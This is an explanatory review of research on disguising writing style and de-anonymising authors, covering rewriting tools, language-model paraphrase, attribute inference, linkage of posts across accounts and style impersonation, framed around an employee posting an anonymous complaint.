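A disguise can hide the author and still fail to be sensible, in PAN's terms. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, trained a program to tell ordinary writing from disguised writing, using texts by 68 people who had done the same tasks as in the founding experiment. On the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, the program scored 89.5% for obfuscated essays and 85% for imitations. The overall score was higher, at 96.6%, because most of the texts were ordinary, and ordinary texts are easier to classify.

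These scores are probably too high, for the same reason that the founding experiment overstated the effect of disguise. All the obfuscated essays described a neighbourhood and all the imitations described a day in the third person, while the ordinary texts were about other things. The words that best marked an obfuscated essay included "near", "theres" and "lots", and those that best marked an imitation included "she", "he" and "beneath". The program may have partly learned to recognise the assignment. Afroz and colleagues replied that the program did equally well without topic-specific words. But "near" and "she" are function words that writers are likely to use in these two assignments, and nobody had written an undisguised essay on either one.

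The program did much worse on unfamiliar material. Afroz and colleagues tried it on winning entries from contests in imitating Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner, and it recognised only 57% of them as imitations. The winners were mostly professional writers, whereas the program had been trained on amateurs' imitations of McCarthy. De Boer and colleagues found no shared features that would make the students' manipulated messages stand out. These results give the company no reliable way to detect the employee's disguise, though she can't assume it will go unnoticed. Even if a detector of this kind flagged a message, the company would learn only that the writer had disguised her style and would still not know who she was.

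### Keeping it up

Disguising one's writing takes concentration, and people get tired. De Boer and colleagues describe the linguist Bredthauer's study of disguised texts from the files of Germany's federal police. These texts were typically shorter than authentic ones, their spelling and grammar mistakes were inconsistent, and the writers tended to slip back into their usual style towards the end of longer texts.

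A murder case shows how a writer can drop a disguise from one letter to the next. Carlson (2023), in *Linguistic Hide-n-Seek*, a master's thesis on 14 disguised messages from criminal cases, describes the killing of Miriam Illes in Pennsylvania in 1999. Afterward, her husband's lawyer received an anonymous letter saying that the husband was innocent. It was full of misspellings, including one of the husband's name, and seemed to come from someone with little education. A few months later, a second letter by the same writer contained only one misspelling and boasted that he had fooled the police into thinking him unintelligent. The police concluded that the husband had written both letters, and a court convicted him of the murder.

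The best-documented long-term disguise is that of Thomas MacMaster, an American man who wrote the blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus* as a Syrian woman named Amina Arraf. Before starting the blog, he had posted as Amina for years in an online discussion group, where he also posted as himself. Afroz and colleagues ran an attribution program on the group's posts, and it attributed none of Amina's to him, so he had kept up two distinct styles at the same time.

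MacMaster disguised his writing less well on the blog. The program could choose between MacMaster, his wife and Amina as she had written in the group, and it attributed 54% of the blog posts to him. The disguise detector flagged only 14% of the posts, which the researchers put down to random error. An investigator using ordinary attribution on one post would have had little better than an even chance of naming the right person, but with all 142 posts, MacMaster would have come out clearly ahead of the other two.

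## Rewriting text with software and language models

Software can reword a text in seconds, without slipping back into the writer's habits as a tired person might. Someone who wants to disguise their writing today would probably ask a language model. The methods researchers built before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, but rewritten texts still fail in many of the same ways.

### Translation and word swaps

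In round-trip translation, software translates a text into another language and back, aiming to change the wording but keep the meaning. Wang and colleagues tried this with Google Translate on the 21 undisguised neighbourhood essays from their replication. With ten candidates, the program from 2012 had picked the right author for 36.6% of the original essays, compared with 10% expected from guessing. This fell to 23.6% after translation through Japanese, 26.5% through German, and 28.9% through German and then Japanese, so adding a second language did not help. With only 21 essays, the drop from 36.6% to 23.6% amounts to about three essays.

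Some sentences changed too little. "It is a really perfect place to live" was left unchanged, as was the misspelling "optomistic", which could help to identify anyone who habitually writes it. Other sentences lost their meaning. One about a woman whose grocery store was a five-minute walk from home was changed to say that she "came from her house 5 minutes from her house".

Other programs change the particular features that a classifier measures. The method in *The Case for Being Average* (2017) moved a text's word frequencies, sentence lengths and similar statistics towards an average. It hid authors better than any other entry in PAN's 2016 contest but lagged behind other entries in producing sensible text. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (Shokri, Levitan and Levitan, 2025) reviews ALISON, a 2024 program that trains its own classifier on short sequences of characters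 and parts of speech. ALISON then finds the phrases that most strongly indicate the author and replaces them until the classifier misidentifies the author.

Programs of this kind often produce strange English. Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *JAMDEC*, ran several methods on a warning that "an ex holding a grudge" can steal someone's identity. Mutant-X, which swaps in synonyms until its classifier fails, wrote that the ex "knows enough to ascend accounts in Your prefix". Translation through German and French turned him into "an old man who holds a knife". Such oddities are also easy to detect. Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, showed that a program could recognise texts altered by the obfuscators of the time with an average F1 of 87%, because the altered texts read less smoothly. (F1 is another name for the F-measure.)

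### Generating new sentences

Fisher and colleagues' own method, JAMDEC, writes each sentence from scratch. It first picks out keywords, partly by finding the words that a language model predicts least well, since these tend to carry the content. A small model then writes many varied sentences containing the keywords. The program discards any that don't follow from the original or are ungrammatical, and outputs one of the rest. If none passes, it keeps the original sentence, which still shows the writer's habits. The model is small enough to run privately, so the writer doesn't have to send her draft to a company.

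JAMDEC's results depended heavily on which attribution program was used to identify the writer. Fisher and colleagues used JAMDEC to rewrite texts by ten writers from the 2012 experiment and measured the drop rate, which shows how far a program's success falls. It was 0.44 for one program and −0.03 for another, which did slightly better on the disguised texts than on the originals. JAMDEC's filters also let through changes of meaning. Where one writer warned that an ex can do damage "in a short amount of time", JAMDEC's version called the ex "short sighted".

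*StyleRemix* (2024) introduced a more precise way to steer the rewriting, using small add-on modules that each shift a language model's output along one dimension of style. Shokri and colleagues list seven dimensions, including formality, length and directness. A writer whose prose is unusually formal and long-winded could have the program make it more casual and brief, and could see which qualities it had changed.

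### Noise with a guarantee

All these methods rest on experiments with particular attackers, so a better attacker may defeat them. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. In the version that applies here, a randomised rewriting procedure M satisfies the guarantee at level ε if, for any two source texts D and D′ and any set V of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ V] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ V]

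This limits a likelihood ratio. If ε is 1, any given output can be at most about 2.7 times as probable when the source is the employee's complaint as when it is any other text. The limit holds however clever the attacker is. But it also applies to comparisons with texts on unrelated subjects, so at a low ε the output can preserve hardly any of the complaint's content.

Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, proposed DP-Prompt, which gets this guarantee from an ordinary language model. The user asks the model for a paraphrase. At each step, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. The procedure clips the scores to a fixed range from b₁ to b₂, divides them by a temperature T, converts them into probabilities and draws a token at random. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens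 more likely. If the paraphrase has n tokens, Utpala and colleagues prove that

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁) / T

provided that the model's training data did not include texts like the private ones. So the guarantee weakens as the text gets longer. Suppose that a paraphrase has 100 tokens, the scores span 10 units and the temperature is 1.5. Then ε is about 1,333, and the ceiling on the likelihood ratio is a number with 580 digits, which is no protection at all. To bring ε down to 1, the temperature would have to be 2,000, and the model would be choosing its words almost at random.

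In practice, any protection at usable settings therefore comes from the paraphrasing. Utpala and colleagues used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 to rewrite reviews by ten authors. The F1 score of a classifier trained on the original film reviews fell by 54%, but that of one trained on rewritten reviews fell by only 10%. The rewrites kept each reviewer's overall verdict but lost most of the personality. One chatty restaurant review included the line "Boy can they throw down!" Its rewrite used the phrase "a splendid establishment for a rendezvous" and omitted that the $8 cocktail normally cost $12.

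This flattening is typical. Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, compared 9,691 web documents with rewrites by two methods of this kind, both built on older models. The rewrites contained far fewer personal pronouns, direct questions and references to time and place, and read more like impersonal reports. One method, based on a version of GPT-2 trained to paraphrase, did not preserve the original style even when it added very little noise, probably because it had learned the style of its training texts. Removing pronouns may help hide the employee, but it also makes her complaint sound less like something that happened to her.

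### Rewriting against a profile of the author

Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, dropped the guarantee and used a language model in two steps. The model first reads five samples of a person's writing and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then uses this profile to rewrite the text to be disguised, aiming to suppress those habits while keeping the meaning.

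The main test measured how well a classifier trained on blog posts by ten people could identify who had written other posts. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly an older language model predicts the words of a text, so a lower number means smoother prose.

| Version of the blog posts | Attacker's F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 41 |
| Strong noise (ε = 25) | 7% | 8,770 |
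| Weak noise (ε = 250) | 61% | 905 |
| ALISON | 30% | 368 |
| Plain paraphrase by Llama | 37% | 56 |
| Neutral style, no profile, by Llama | 24% | 42 |
| Style profile, by Llama | 26% | 42 |
| Style profile, by MiniCPM | 49% | 62 |

Strong noise hid the bloggers best but made their posts unreadable. The protection came almost entirely from the damage to the text, because the formal privacy guarantee at that setting (ε = 25) still allows a likelihood ratio of about 72 billion. Weak noise made the posts awkward and left the bloggers nearly as exposed as before.

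Khan and colleagues credit the profile for their success, but their table offers little support for this. The same model hid the bloggers slightly better when it was given no profile and asked for a neutral style. On a set of Google reviews, the profile did slightly better, with an F1 of 21% against 23% (lower is better). They also report that the profile helps to preserve content, but rewrites with and without it scored almost the same on their main measure of similarity to the original blog posts.

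The choice of model mattered much more. With MiniCPM, another small model, the same method left the attacker at 49%. MiniCPM's rewrites also stayed closer in meaning to the originals, so Llama may have hidden the bloggers partly by changing what they said. One Llama rewrite turned "an interesting article on human stupidity" into a piece about "human behavior patterns". Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a low F1 can reflect lost content as well as a hidden style.

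They also retrained the attacker on rewritten reviews. On the nine Google reviewers, its F1 was 35%, still far below the 77% on the originals, but guessing among nine people would be right only about 11% of the time.

### The same defence against a current model

Desai and colleagues tested rewriting against much stronger attackers. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each text's style less identifiable while keeping its content and meaning. Argon produced two rewrites of each text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author, again with no list of candidates. The table shows how often they succeeded, averaged over the two rewrites.

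| Texts | Opus 5.5, before | Opus 5.5, after | Argon, before | Argon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Public peer reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

On Reddit, rewriting cut the share of accounts that Opus 5.5 could name from 16.8% to 10.4%, so it still named about six accounts for every ten it had named before. Rewriting helped private reviewers most and people who wrote stories or papers least. It did very little for writers whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar. Of 34 stories by these writers, the model attributed 32 correctly before the rewrite and 27.5 on average afterwards.

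These results are not directly comparable with Khan and colleagues' fall from 66% to 26%, which looks much better, because the number of possible authors differs. Khan and colleagues' 26% is not far above chance, since a random guess among ten bloggers is right one time in ten. A random guess among all Reddit accounts is almost never right, so 10% is a serious risk of exposure.

The attackers also rely on different evidence. Khan and colleagues' classifier had learned only the differences between ten people's posts, and much of that was surface habit that a rewrite removes. Opus 5.5 was trained on a large part of the public web, so it may have learned what a person works on, which arguments they repeat and what stories they tell. A good rewrite keeps all of this. A classifier trained only on original texts may also fail just because rewritten prose differs from its training data, whereas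 a current model has been trained on a great deal of AI-written prose.

Someone determined to identify an author could probably do better than the table suggests. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the same prompt they used for ordinary texts, without instructions to look past the wording. They also did not test Claude Fable 5.2, their strongest model, on the rewrites.

An attacker might also try to undo the rewrite. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025), language models took turns disguising a text and imitating its author's style. The disguise usually had the stronger effect, but over repeated cycles the imitation restored parts of the original style. An employer would learn little from this, since a model that imitates a suspect can make anyone's text sound like hers.

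### Reviews that were already AI-written

Another result from Desai and colleagues seems to show that AI prose hides its author almost completely. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 public peer reviews as AI-written, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of them, compared with 45% of the reviews that Pangram labelled human.

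Different people wrote the two groups of reviews, so the comparison is not controlled. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may be less well known, or may put less of their own knowledge into them. The model may also have supplied the criticisms, not just the wording, in which case little of the text came from the reviewer to begin with. The prompt for identifying authors asked for a human, so a model that recognised a text as AI-written sometimes declined to name anyone.

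The rewriting experiment is closer to a fair test because it compares the same reviews before and after rewriting. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 36% of the public reviews that Pangram had not labelled as AI-written, and for about 25% once those reviews had been rewritten. For reviews that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, the figure was 2%. Rewriting therefore explains roughly a third of the gap between the two groups. The rest probably comes from who the reviewers were and how much they contributed to the reviews. The employee can't expect a 2% risk if she writes a detailed complaint herself and has a model polish it.

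### Some writers gain much more than others

Results also vary widely between individuals, which averages do not show. Shokri and colleagues studied 25 people who had written Yelp reviews, film reviews or blog posts. They trained authorship verification programs for each person, then asked GPT-4 and a small Llama model to paraphrase the texts to hide the author.

The strongest verifiers, built on the language model BERT, had an average F1 of 94% on the original texts, 63% after GPT-4's rewrites and 50% after Llama's. One film reviewer's score fell from 99% to about 1% with either model, while another's fell only from 98% to about 85%. A third went from 99% to 0% with Llama but only to 72% with GPT-4. Llama, the smaller model, hid people better on average, but Shokri and colleagues did not check whether it had kept the meaning, so its advantage may come from changing the texts more.

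Testing a disguise with the wrong program could also mislead a writer. After GPT-4 rewrote a Yelp reviewer's text, one verifier scored 19% on that reviewer and the BERT verifier scored 84%.

To help people whom a general prompt fails to hide, Shokri and colleagues found the feature that contributed most to identifying each author and told the model to change it. This worked better than the general prompt but only partly closed the gap in how well different authors were hidden. It also requires a classifier and hundreds of samples of the author's writing, which few people have.

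### Signs that software has been at work

Text disguised by a language model may be recognisable as AI-written even when it no longer reveals its author. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from each of four language models. The prompt told the models to keep the substance and structure of each human passage but not its wording, which is close to what a disguise does. Pangram, a commercial detector, missed at most 2% of the AI passages in any combination of model and genre, and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the human passages in any genre. It still worked on passages run through StealthGPT, a tool meant to make AI text look human. The other two commercial detectors missed up to 7% of AI passages and were easier to fool with such a tool. The language models tested are now old, and Jabarian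 and Imas expect both detectors and methods of evading them to keep adapting.

Current language models can make the same judgement. In a sample of texts from Desai and colleagues' collection in which a model had written or edited a person's ideas, Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose as AI-written in 81% of cases and the ideas as human in 99%. The first rate would probably be higher for full rewrites alone, because some of the texts had only tiny edits. An analyst at the employee's company could thus learn that a person had used a model to reword their own ideas.

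This would not reveal who the employee is, and AI prose is now too common to be suspicious on its own. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of the text in a filtered collection of web pages from August 2026 was AI-generated. The greater danger is that readers will think her complaint is fake.

Invisible characters leave a more unusual trace. Unicode, the standard system for encoding text, includes characters that take up no space on screen. If one is inside the word "the", a reader sees nothing odd, but a program counting that word misses it. Dilworth (2026), in *StegoStylo*, recommends putting them in at least a third of a text's words. He tested this on one nine-word sentence by measuring how well altered copies matched the original. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when three words contained an invisible character, and to zero when seven did.

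That shows only that a simple program fails to match words it can't read. An analyst can delete all the invisible characters with one command, which restores the original text and all the writer's habits. Any well-designed attribution program should do this before it counts anything. The characters can also make the text easier to link to its writer, since very few people put them in their prose. Dilworth himself points readers to instructions for finding them.

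### Choosing a method and checking the result

For most people, the best place to start is a language model that runs on their own computer, so that the draft never reaches another company. The Llama model that Khan and colleagues used is small enough for this. The request can simply ask the model to rewrite the text in a plain, neutral style and keep every fact. Including a profile of the author's habits seems to add little. Round-trip translation is a weaker option for someone who has only offline translation software. Adding noise loses too much meaning for the protection it gives.

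Wang and colleagues suggest combining an automatic rewrite with manual disguise. Doing the manual part first makes sense, because the employee may bring her habits back into any sentence she edits after the automatic rewrite.

She should then compare the two versions line by line. If whole sentences, favourite phrases or misspellings have survived, the rewrite changed too little. A change to a number, a name or the order of events may have turned a true complaint into a false one. Vague wording, such as "behavior patterns" in place of "stupidity", is also a warning sign. She can also quickly search the file for invisible characters that the software may have left behind.

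The more demanding check is to ask a strong current model to name the author of the original and then of the rewrite, several times each. She should also ask it whether the same person wrote the rewrite and her signed posts, since her employer could make the same comparison. Both checks show her text to the company that runs the model, which she may not want.

If the model names her from the original but not from the rewrite, the rewrite has helped against that model. If it names her from neither, she has learned nothing about the rewrite. If it names her from both, it may be relying on the facts in the complaint, and she would have to decide which of them to leave out.

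## What a rewrite leaves behind in subject matter and across many posts

Even if a rewrite removes every trace of the employee's style, her complaint still describes events that only some people saw. If she posts again from the same account, an attacker can also combine what the two posts reveal.

### How much the subject gives away

Desai and colleagues measured how often a model can identify a text's author from its topic. They used 34 new papers on language technology that a detector had classed as written by people. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 either five keywords about a paper or its title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, one senior and one early in their career. They told the model that they were not asking who wrote the paper. It named a co-author for 4 of the 34 papers (12%) from the keywords and for 53% from the title and abstract. With the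 full text and the usual question about authorship, the figure was 76%.

The comparison slightly overstates how much the topic contributes, because the model could give two names from the abstract and only one from the full text. An abstract also contains some of its authors' phrasing. Still, a faithful paraphrase would probably leave much of that 53% intact, which helps explain why rewriting protected the writers of papers so little.

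Research papers are an extreme case, since each should say something new and few people work on any one problem. A complaint about unpaid overtime is more general, closer to the five keywords, while a complaint about what the chief executive said in one meeting is specific, closer to the abstract.

Some clues, such as a citation of the writer's own work, are much stronger than a topic. Of the 1,559 public peer reviews in the study, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these and for 17% of the rest. Part of the gap has other causes, because the rest included many AI-written reviews, and reviewers who have relevant papers to cite may be better known. But leaving out the AI-written reviews raised Gemini 4 Argon's success rate on reviews without a self-citation only from 12% to 25%, compared with 76% on reviews with a self-citation.

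The models' explanations also suggest that content matters more than form. Fable 5.2 cited technical reasoning or references to earlier work more often when it was right about a reviewer, and commented on the layout of the review more often when it was wrong. For one review in *Nature Sustainability*, it based a correct answer on three clues: the reviewer claimed to be "primarily a wellbeing researcher", took a specialist's position on whether long-run economic growth makes people happier, and used British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. A change of style would have removed only the spelling and syntax.

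### Guessing traits and removing the clues

A text can reveal where its writer lives even when it contains no place names for software to find and delete. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment that calls "this left shark thing" hilarious and adds that the writer walked over to see it live after final exams. The left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. A reader who knows this can infer that the writer lived there and was probably a student.

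Staab and colleagues therefore used one language model to find the clues and another to remove them. The first infers eight traits, including age, sex, location, occupation and income, and gives its reasoning. The second edits the passages that led to those inferences. The cycle then repeats on the edited text, which catches separate clues that reveal the same trait. If a writer says that she was 9 when the first iPhone came out and that she is now 25, either statement reveals her age even if the other is deleted.

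The test used 426 collections of Reddit comments, each up to about 700 words. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the writers' traits correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked names, places and similar details. After three rounds of guessing and editing, it guessed 45.3% correctly, and after five rounds 41.6%. Software that only paraphrased the comments barely helped. When GPT-4 edited the comments without seeing the guesses, five rounds protected people less than two rounds with the guesses.

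Much of the information that remained was broad. After three rounds of editing, GPT-4 could still name the right country 46% of the time but the right city only 1.3% of the time. This protects authors better than the overall figure suggests, because knowing someone's country narrows the search far less than knowing their city. A model can also guess some traits from the subject alone. In one case, the editor had removed every other sign that the author was a woman, but the model still guessed correctly because the comment was about shades of lipstick. Random guesses about traits with few possible values, such as gender or income level, are often right, and *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that editing cannot prevent such guesses.

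Human judges rated the edited texts at about 0.9 out of 1 for readability throughout, but their rating for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round of editing to 0.67 after three. The privacy figures probably overstate the protection today, because GPT-4 both guided the editing and acted as the final attacker, and current models would detect more.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, applied a similar idea to authorship. Their attacker, built on GPT-4.1, compares a news article with a suspect's earlier articles and explains which features point to that person. The program turns this explanation into instructions for a rewrite, such as replacing specialist terms or shifting the article's emphasis, so the rewrite can change content as well as style.

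| Version of the article | F1 when testing one suspect | True author in top three, no suspect given |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.76 | 3.5% |
| Rewrite guided by the attacker's explanation | 0.56 | 1.2% |

Half of the articles in the one-suspect test were by the suspect, so 0.56 is close to guessing. But the rewrite fooled the same attacker that had supplied its instructions, and a different attacker may rely on other features. Zhang and Zhang report that the meaning was largely unchanged according to a similarity check, but they don't give the scores.

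Hiding eight standard traits may not be enough to prevent someone from naming a person, because the decisive detail is often something unusual, such as a niche project. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, worked with 53 real interviews in which people described how they use AI. All 53 were traceable to a particular person or small group. They first had a model find whatever in each interview could identify that speaker, then masked those passages and wrote vaguer replacements. Three AI agents with web search tried to identify the speakers:

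| Treatment of the interviews | Speakers identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Software that masks names and similar details | 26–40 |
| Editing guided by guesses about the eight traits | 10–12 |
| Editing guided by each interview's own clues | 0–7 |

The ranges cover the different attackers and, in the last row, different versions of the method. To measure how much information was lost, Li and colleagues checked how many links between a speaker's background and what the speaker said could still be recovered from the edited interviews, and found that between 72% and 76% could. A researcher might accept that loss, but a complaint may fail if the missing links include the reason the writer was in a position to know.

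The writer could instead replace true details with false ones. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on synthetic interviews based on public information about real people. After names were masked, 85% of a sample of identifiable interviews could still be identified by at least one attacker. Plausible false details halved the attackers' average accuracy, although several models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. False details are a bad choice for a whistleblower, because if the employee moves the meeting to another city, the company can truthfully reply that no such meeting took place. She would do better to be vague, for example by writing "a senior manager" instead of a job title that only one person holds.

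### Why posts add up

A bit of information halves the number of people who could be the author. Halving 8 billion people about 33 times leaves one. Suppose that each of someone's posts supplies 2 bits, which rules out three-quarters of the remaining people. This is the same as a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the true author. If the posts are independent, their bits add up:

16 posts × 2 bits = 32 bits

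8,000,000,000 / 2³² ≈ 2 people

No single post comes close to identifying the writer. An employer trying to pick the writer out of 10,000 current and former staff has a much easier task, since it needs only a little over 13 bits, which seven such posts would provide.

Real posts usually give less because they overlap. Someone who mentions Leeds in ten posts reveals her city only once. Facts about a person are also often related, so readers who already know she is a nurse learn little from a post about night shifts. Suppose the first post gives 2 bits of information and each later post gives half as much new information as the one before. The total never reaches 4 bits, however much she writes, and about 500 million people could still be the author.

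With habits of style, repetition helps the attacker until the habit is well measured. A writer may use "because" twice in a single short post by chance, but sixteen posts give a fair idea of how often she uses it. In Zhang and Zhang's tests, the attacker's F1 rose from 0.67 with 10 of the suspect's known articles to 0.80 with 200, and levelled off at around 300.

Language models are also good at combining clues that reveal little separately. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat the attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. In the setting where the attacker had the least information, the agents identified 79% of people, while a traditional matching program identified 56%.

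### Sixteen Reddit comments

*Keep It Private* (Bao and Carpuat, 2024) measured how much easier Reddit users are to identify as their comments accumulate. It used LUAR, the author-recognition model from 2021, to search for 100 users among 68,000 by matching their comments against other comments by each user. The right user was among LUAR's top eight matches 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16. Narrowing 68,000 people to eight takes about 13 bits, so for most users the 16 comments supplied at least 0.8 bits each on average.

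Small changes disrupted this attack. Putting the comments in lower case and removing line breaks, repeated spaces and repeated punctuation cut the 93% to 30%, while translating them into German and back cut it only to 56%. Such small changes are unlikely to keep working, because an attacker can make the same changes to the known comments before comparing them.

Bao and Carpuat also trained small language models to rewrite comments, rewarding rewrites that LUAR scored as unlike the original, that kept its meaning and that were grammatical. LUAR found only 4% of users from 16 comments rewritten by one of these models, partly because the model had been trained against LUAR. A simpler verification program, which compares short sequences of characters in two sets of comments, did worse on the rewrites than on the originals when it had two or four comments. With about eight or more, the rewriting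 made no difference. A person might therefore be hard to find among 68,000 users but still be matched to her known posts in a direct comparison.

The rewrites also introduced errors. One original said that 25% of somebody's comments were "half true", and the rewrite said that 25% were false.

### Choosing the rewrites together

Most rewriting tools handle each post separately, so they can leave the same trace in every post. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, instead choose the rewrites of an account's posts jointly. They divide each account's posts into two equal sets, as if they came from two accounts that an attacker wants to link. A model first summarises each post, and another writes four new versions from the summary. The program discards the two versions closest in style to the original. It then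 goes through the posts one at a time and gives each remaining version c a score:

L(c) = α · s_partner(c) − (1 − α) · s_crowd(c)

Here s_partner is the similarity between the set that would contain c and the same person's other set, and s_crowd is that set's average similarity to the eight most similar sets by other people. Both are measured with LUAR. The weight α is 0.6, so avoiding a match with oneself counts somewhat more than blending in. The method selects the c with the lowest score.

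Suppose version A gives a partner similarity of 0.70 and a crowd similarity of 0.60. Its score is 0.6 × 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.18. If version B gives 0.60 and 0.65, its score is 0.10, and the program chooses B because its score is lower. When several versions score almost equally well, the program chooses the one whose set shares the fewest character sequences with the person's other set.

The main test used Reddit posts about financial hardship by 250 people. The attacker received one set of a person's posts and looked for the other set by the same person. The table shows how often LUAR's top eight matches included the right person. Random guessing would succeed 3% of the time. The trained rewriter is Bao and Carpuat's method, and JAMDEC is the program that builds new sentences from keywords.

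| Posts in each set | Untouched | Trained rewriter | JAMDEC | Joint selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 18% | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 81% | 38% | 14% | 7% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% | 27% | 12% |
| 8 | 100% | 86% | 42% | 32% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 75% | 61% |

Joint selection did best at every size, but with 16 posts in each set the attacker still usually succeeded. The trained rewriter did far worse here than in its own test, partly because 250 people are a much smaller group than 68,000. Another reason is probably that the earlier attacker compared rewritten comments with untouched ones. Here the same program rewrote both sets, so any quirk it adds or fails to remove appears in both.

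The selection step uses LUAR, so the table could exaggerate the benefit. Ma and colleagues therefore also tried an attacker that counts sequences of characters and words and played no part in the selection. With 16 posts in each set, its top eight matches included the right person for 79% of accounts when the posts were untouched, 64% after the trained rewriter, 40% after JAMDEC and 22% after joint selection, so joint selection had an advantage even when LUAR was not the attacker. When the researchers ran the method on the same candidate rewrites without joint selection, accounts became easier to link as the sets grew, while the scores for meaning hardly changed.

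The meaning scores come from a program that estimates whether a rewrite follows from the original. With 16 posts in each set, joint selection and the trained rewriter both scored about 73 out of 100, and JAMDEC scored 46. Ma and colleagues did not have people rate the results.

Joint selection does not solve the problem of revealing subject matter, because it deliberately keeps the main events of each post, including details such as the name of a disease. None of the attackers in the main test was a current language model that could reason about those details. The method also has less text to work with in very short posts such as tweets, and Ma and colleagues leave stronger attackers that adapt to it to future work. They also warn that making an account resemble its neighbours may lead an attacker to blame one of them.

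An individual would have trouble using the method as it stands. It requires many other people's posts for comparison, and it selects the versions of all the posts in a history at once, while most people post over months or years. She could still adapt it by generating several versions of each new post and publishing the one that least resembles her earlier posts, but that would not change what she has already published.

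### Disguising posts, splitting an account or ending it

Reddit users create "throwaway accounts" to keep parts of their lives separate, as Bao and Carpuat mention. The table above gives some idea of how well this works, because its attacker tries to link two sets of posts by the same person. Among 250 people, the attacker matched two accounts 46% of the time when each had a single undisguised post, and 98% of the time when each had four. Splitting one long account into two shorter ones therefore gives little protection from someone with a short list of suspects. It helps more when the accounts stay very short, the posts are disguised and the attacker has to search a large site.

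People also have to divide their accounts by subject. If two accounts mention the same employer, town and hobby, an attacker can link them without looking at style. Someone who wants to discuss her health and her job should use a separate account for each and avoid mentioning facts from one in the other.

People who close an account reveal nothing more through it, but their old posts may survive in archives and trained models. Opening a new account helps only if they don't return to the same forums with the same stories.

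The employee's best choice is an account she uses only once. She should rewrite the complaint, make its most specific details vaguer and not answer questions underneath it. Every reply adds to the sample of her writing and may narrow down who was in the room.

A pseudonymous blogger has to keep the same name, because readers follow it. Rewriting every post makes the blog harder to link to the blogger's other writing, but the protection weakens as the archive grows. It would help to decide at the start which facts to reveal under the pseudonym, such as a country and a profession, and to keep to that list. Repeating those facts tells an attacker almost nothing new, but adding one new detail a month eventually reveals enough to identify the blogger.

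## Can a model be stopped from writing like a particular person

Disguising the complaint doesn't stop someone from writing something new in the employee's name. A fraudster could copy the style of her blog in an email asking a colleague for a payment, or a manager could forge a message in which she admits to posting the review.

Whether the forgery works depends partly on whom it has to convince, since a colleague glancing at an email may be easier to fool than software that checks authorship. It also depends on how the forger uses the model. The easier method is prompting, where the forger pastes in samples of the target's writing and asks for more in the same style. Fine-tuning takes more work and changes the model itself by training it further on the target's writing.

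### Fooling verification software

People forged each other's messages long before language models existed. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world. For almost three years afterwards, he emailed her family and friends posing as her. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he did the same. The emails fooled some recipients for a time, but forensic linguists found that he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than she had.

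Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o could copy people more thoroughly. They gave it samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. They used four kinds of prompt, from a one-sentence request to a long procedure in which the model wrote several plans and drafts and voted for the best. Six verification methods then compared each imitation with the person's real writing and produced a likelihood ratio.

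Most of the ratios pointed to a different author, and the elaborate prompts did no better overall than the single-sentence prompt. The methods rejected imitated tweets most strongly and imitated emails least. This fits *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), in which models copied ordinary people's emails and news articles better than their blogs and forum posts. Only one of the six methods, a neural network called AdHominem, often gave inconclusive results.

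Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to people repeating their favourite words and phrases, while GPT-4o varied its wording more than the people it imitated. LUAR may therefore have detected signs of machine-written prose as well as differences in style. A forger could try to make the wording more repetitive by lowering the model's temperature, which Zeng and Nini left at its default.

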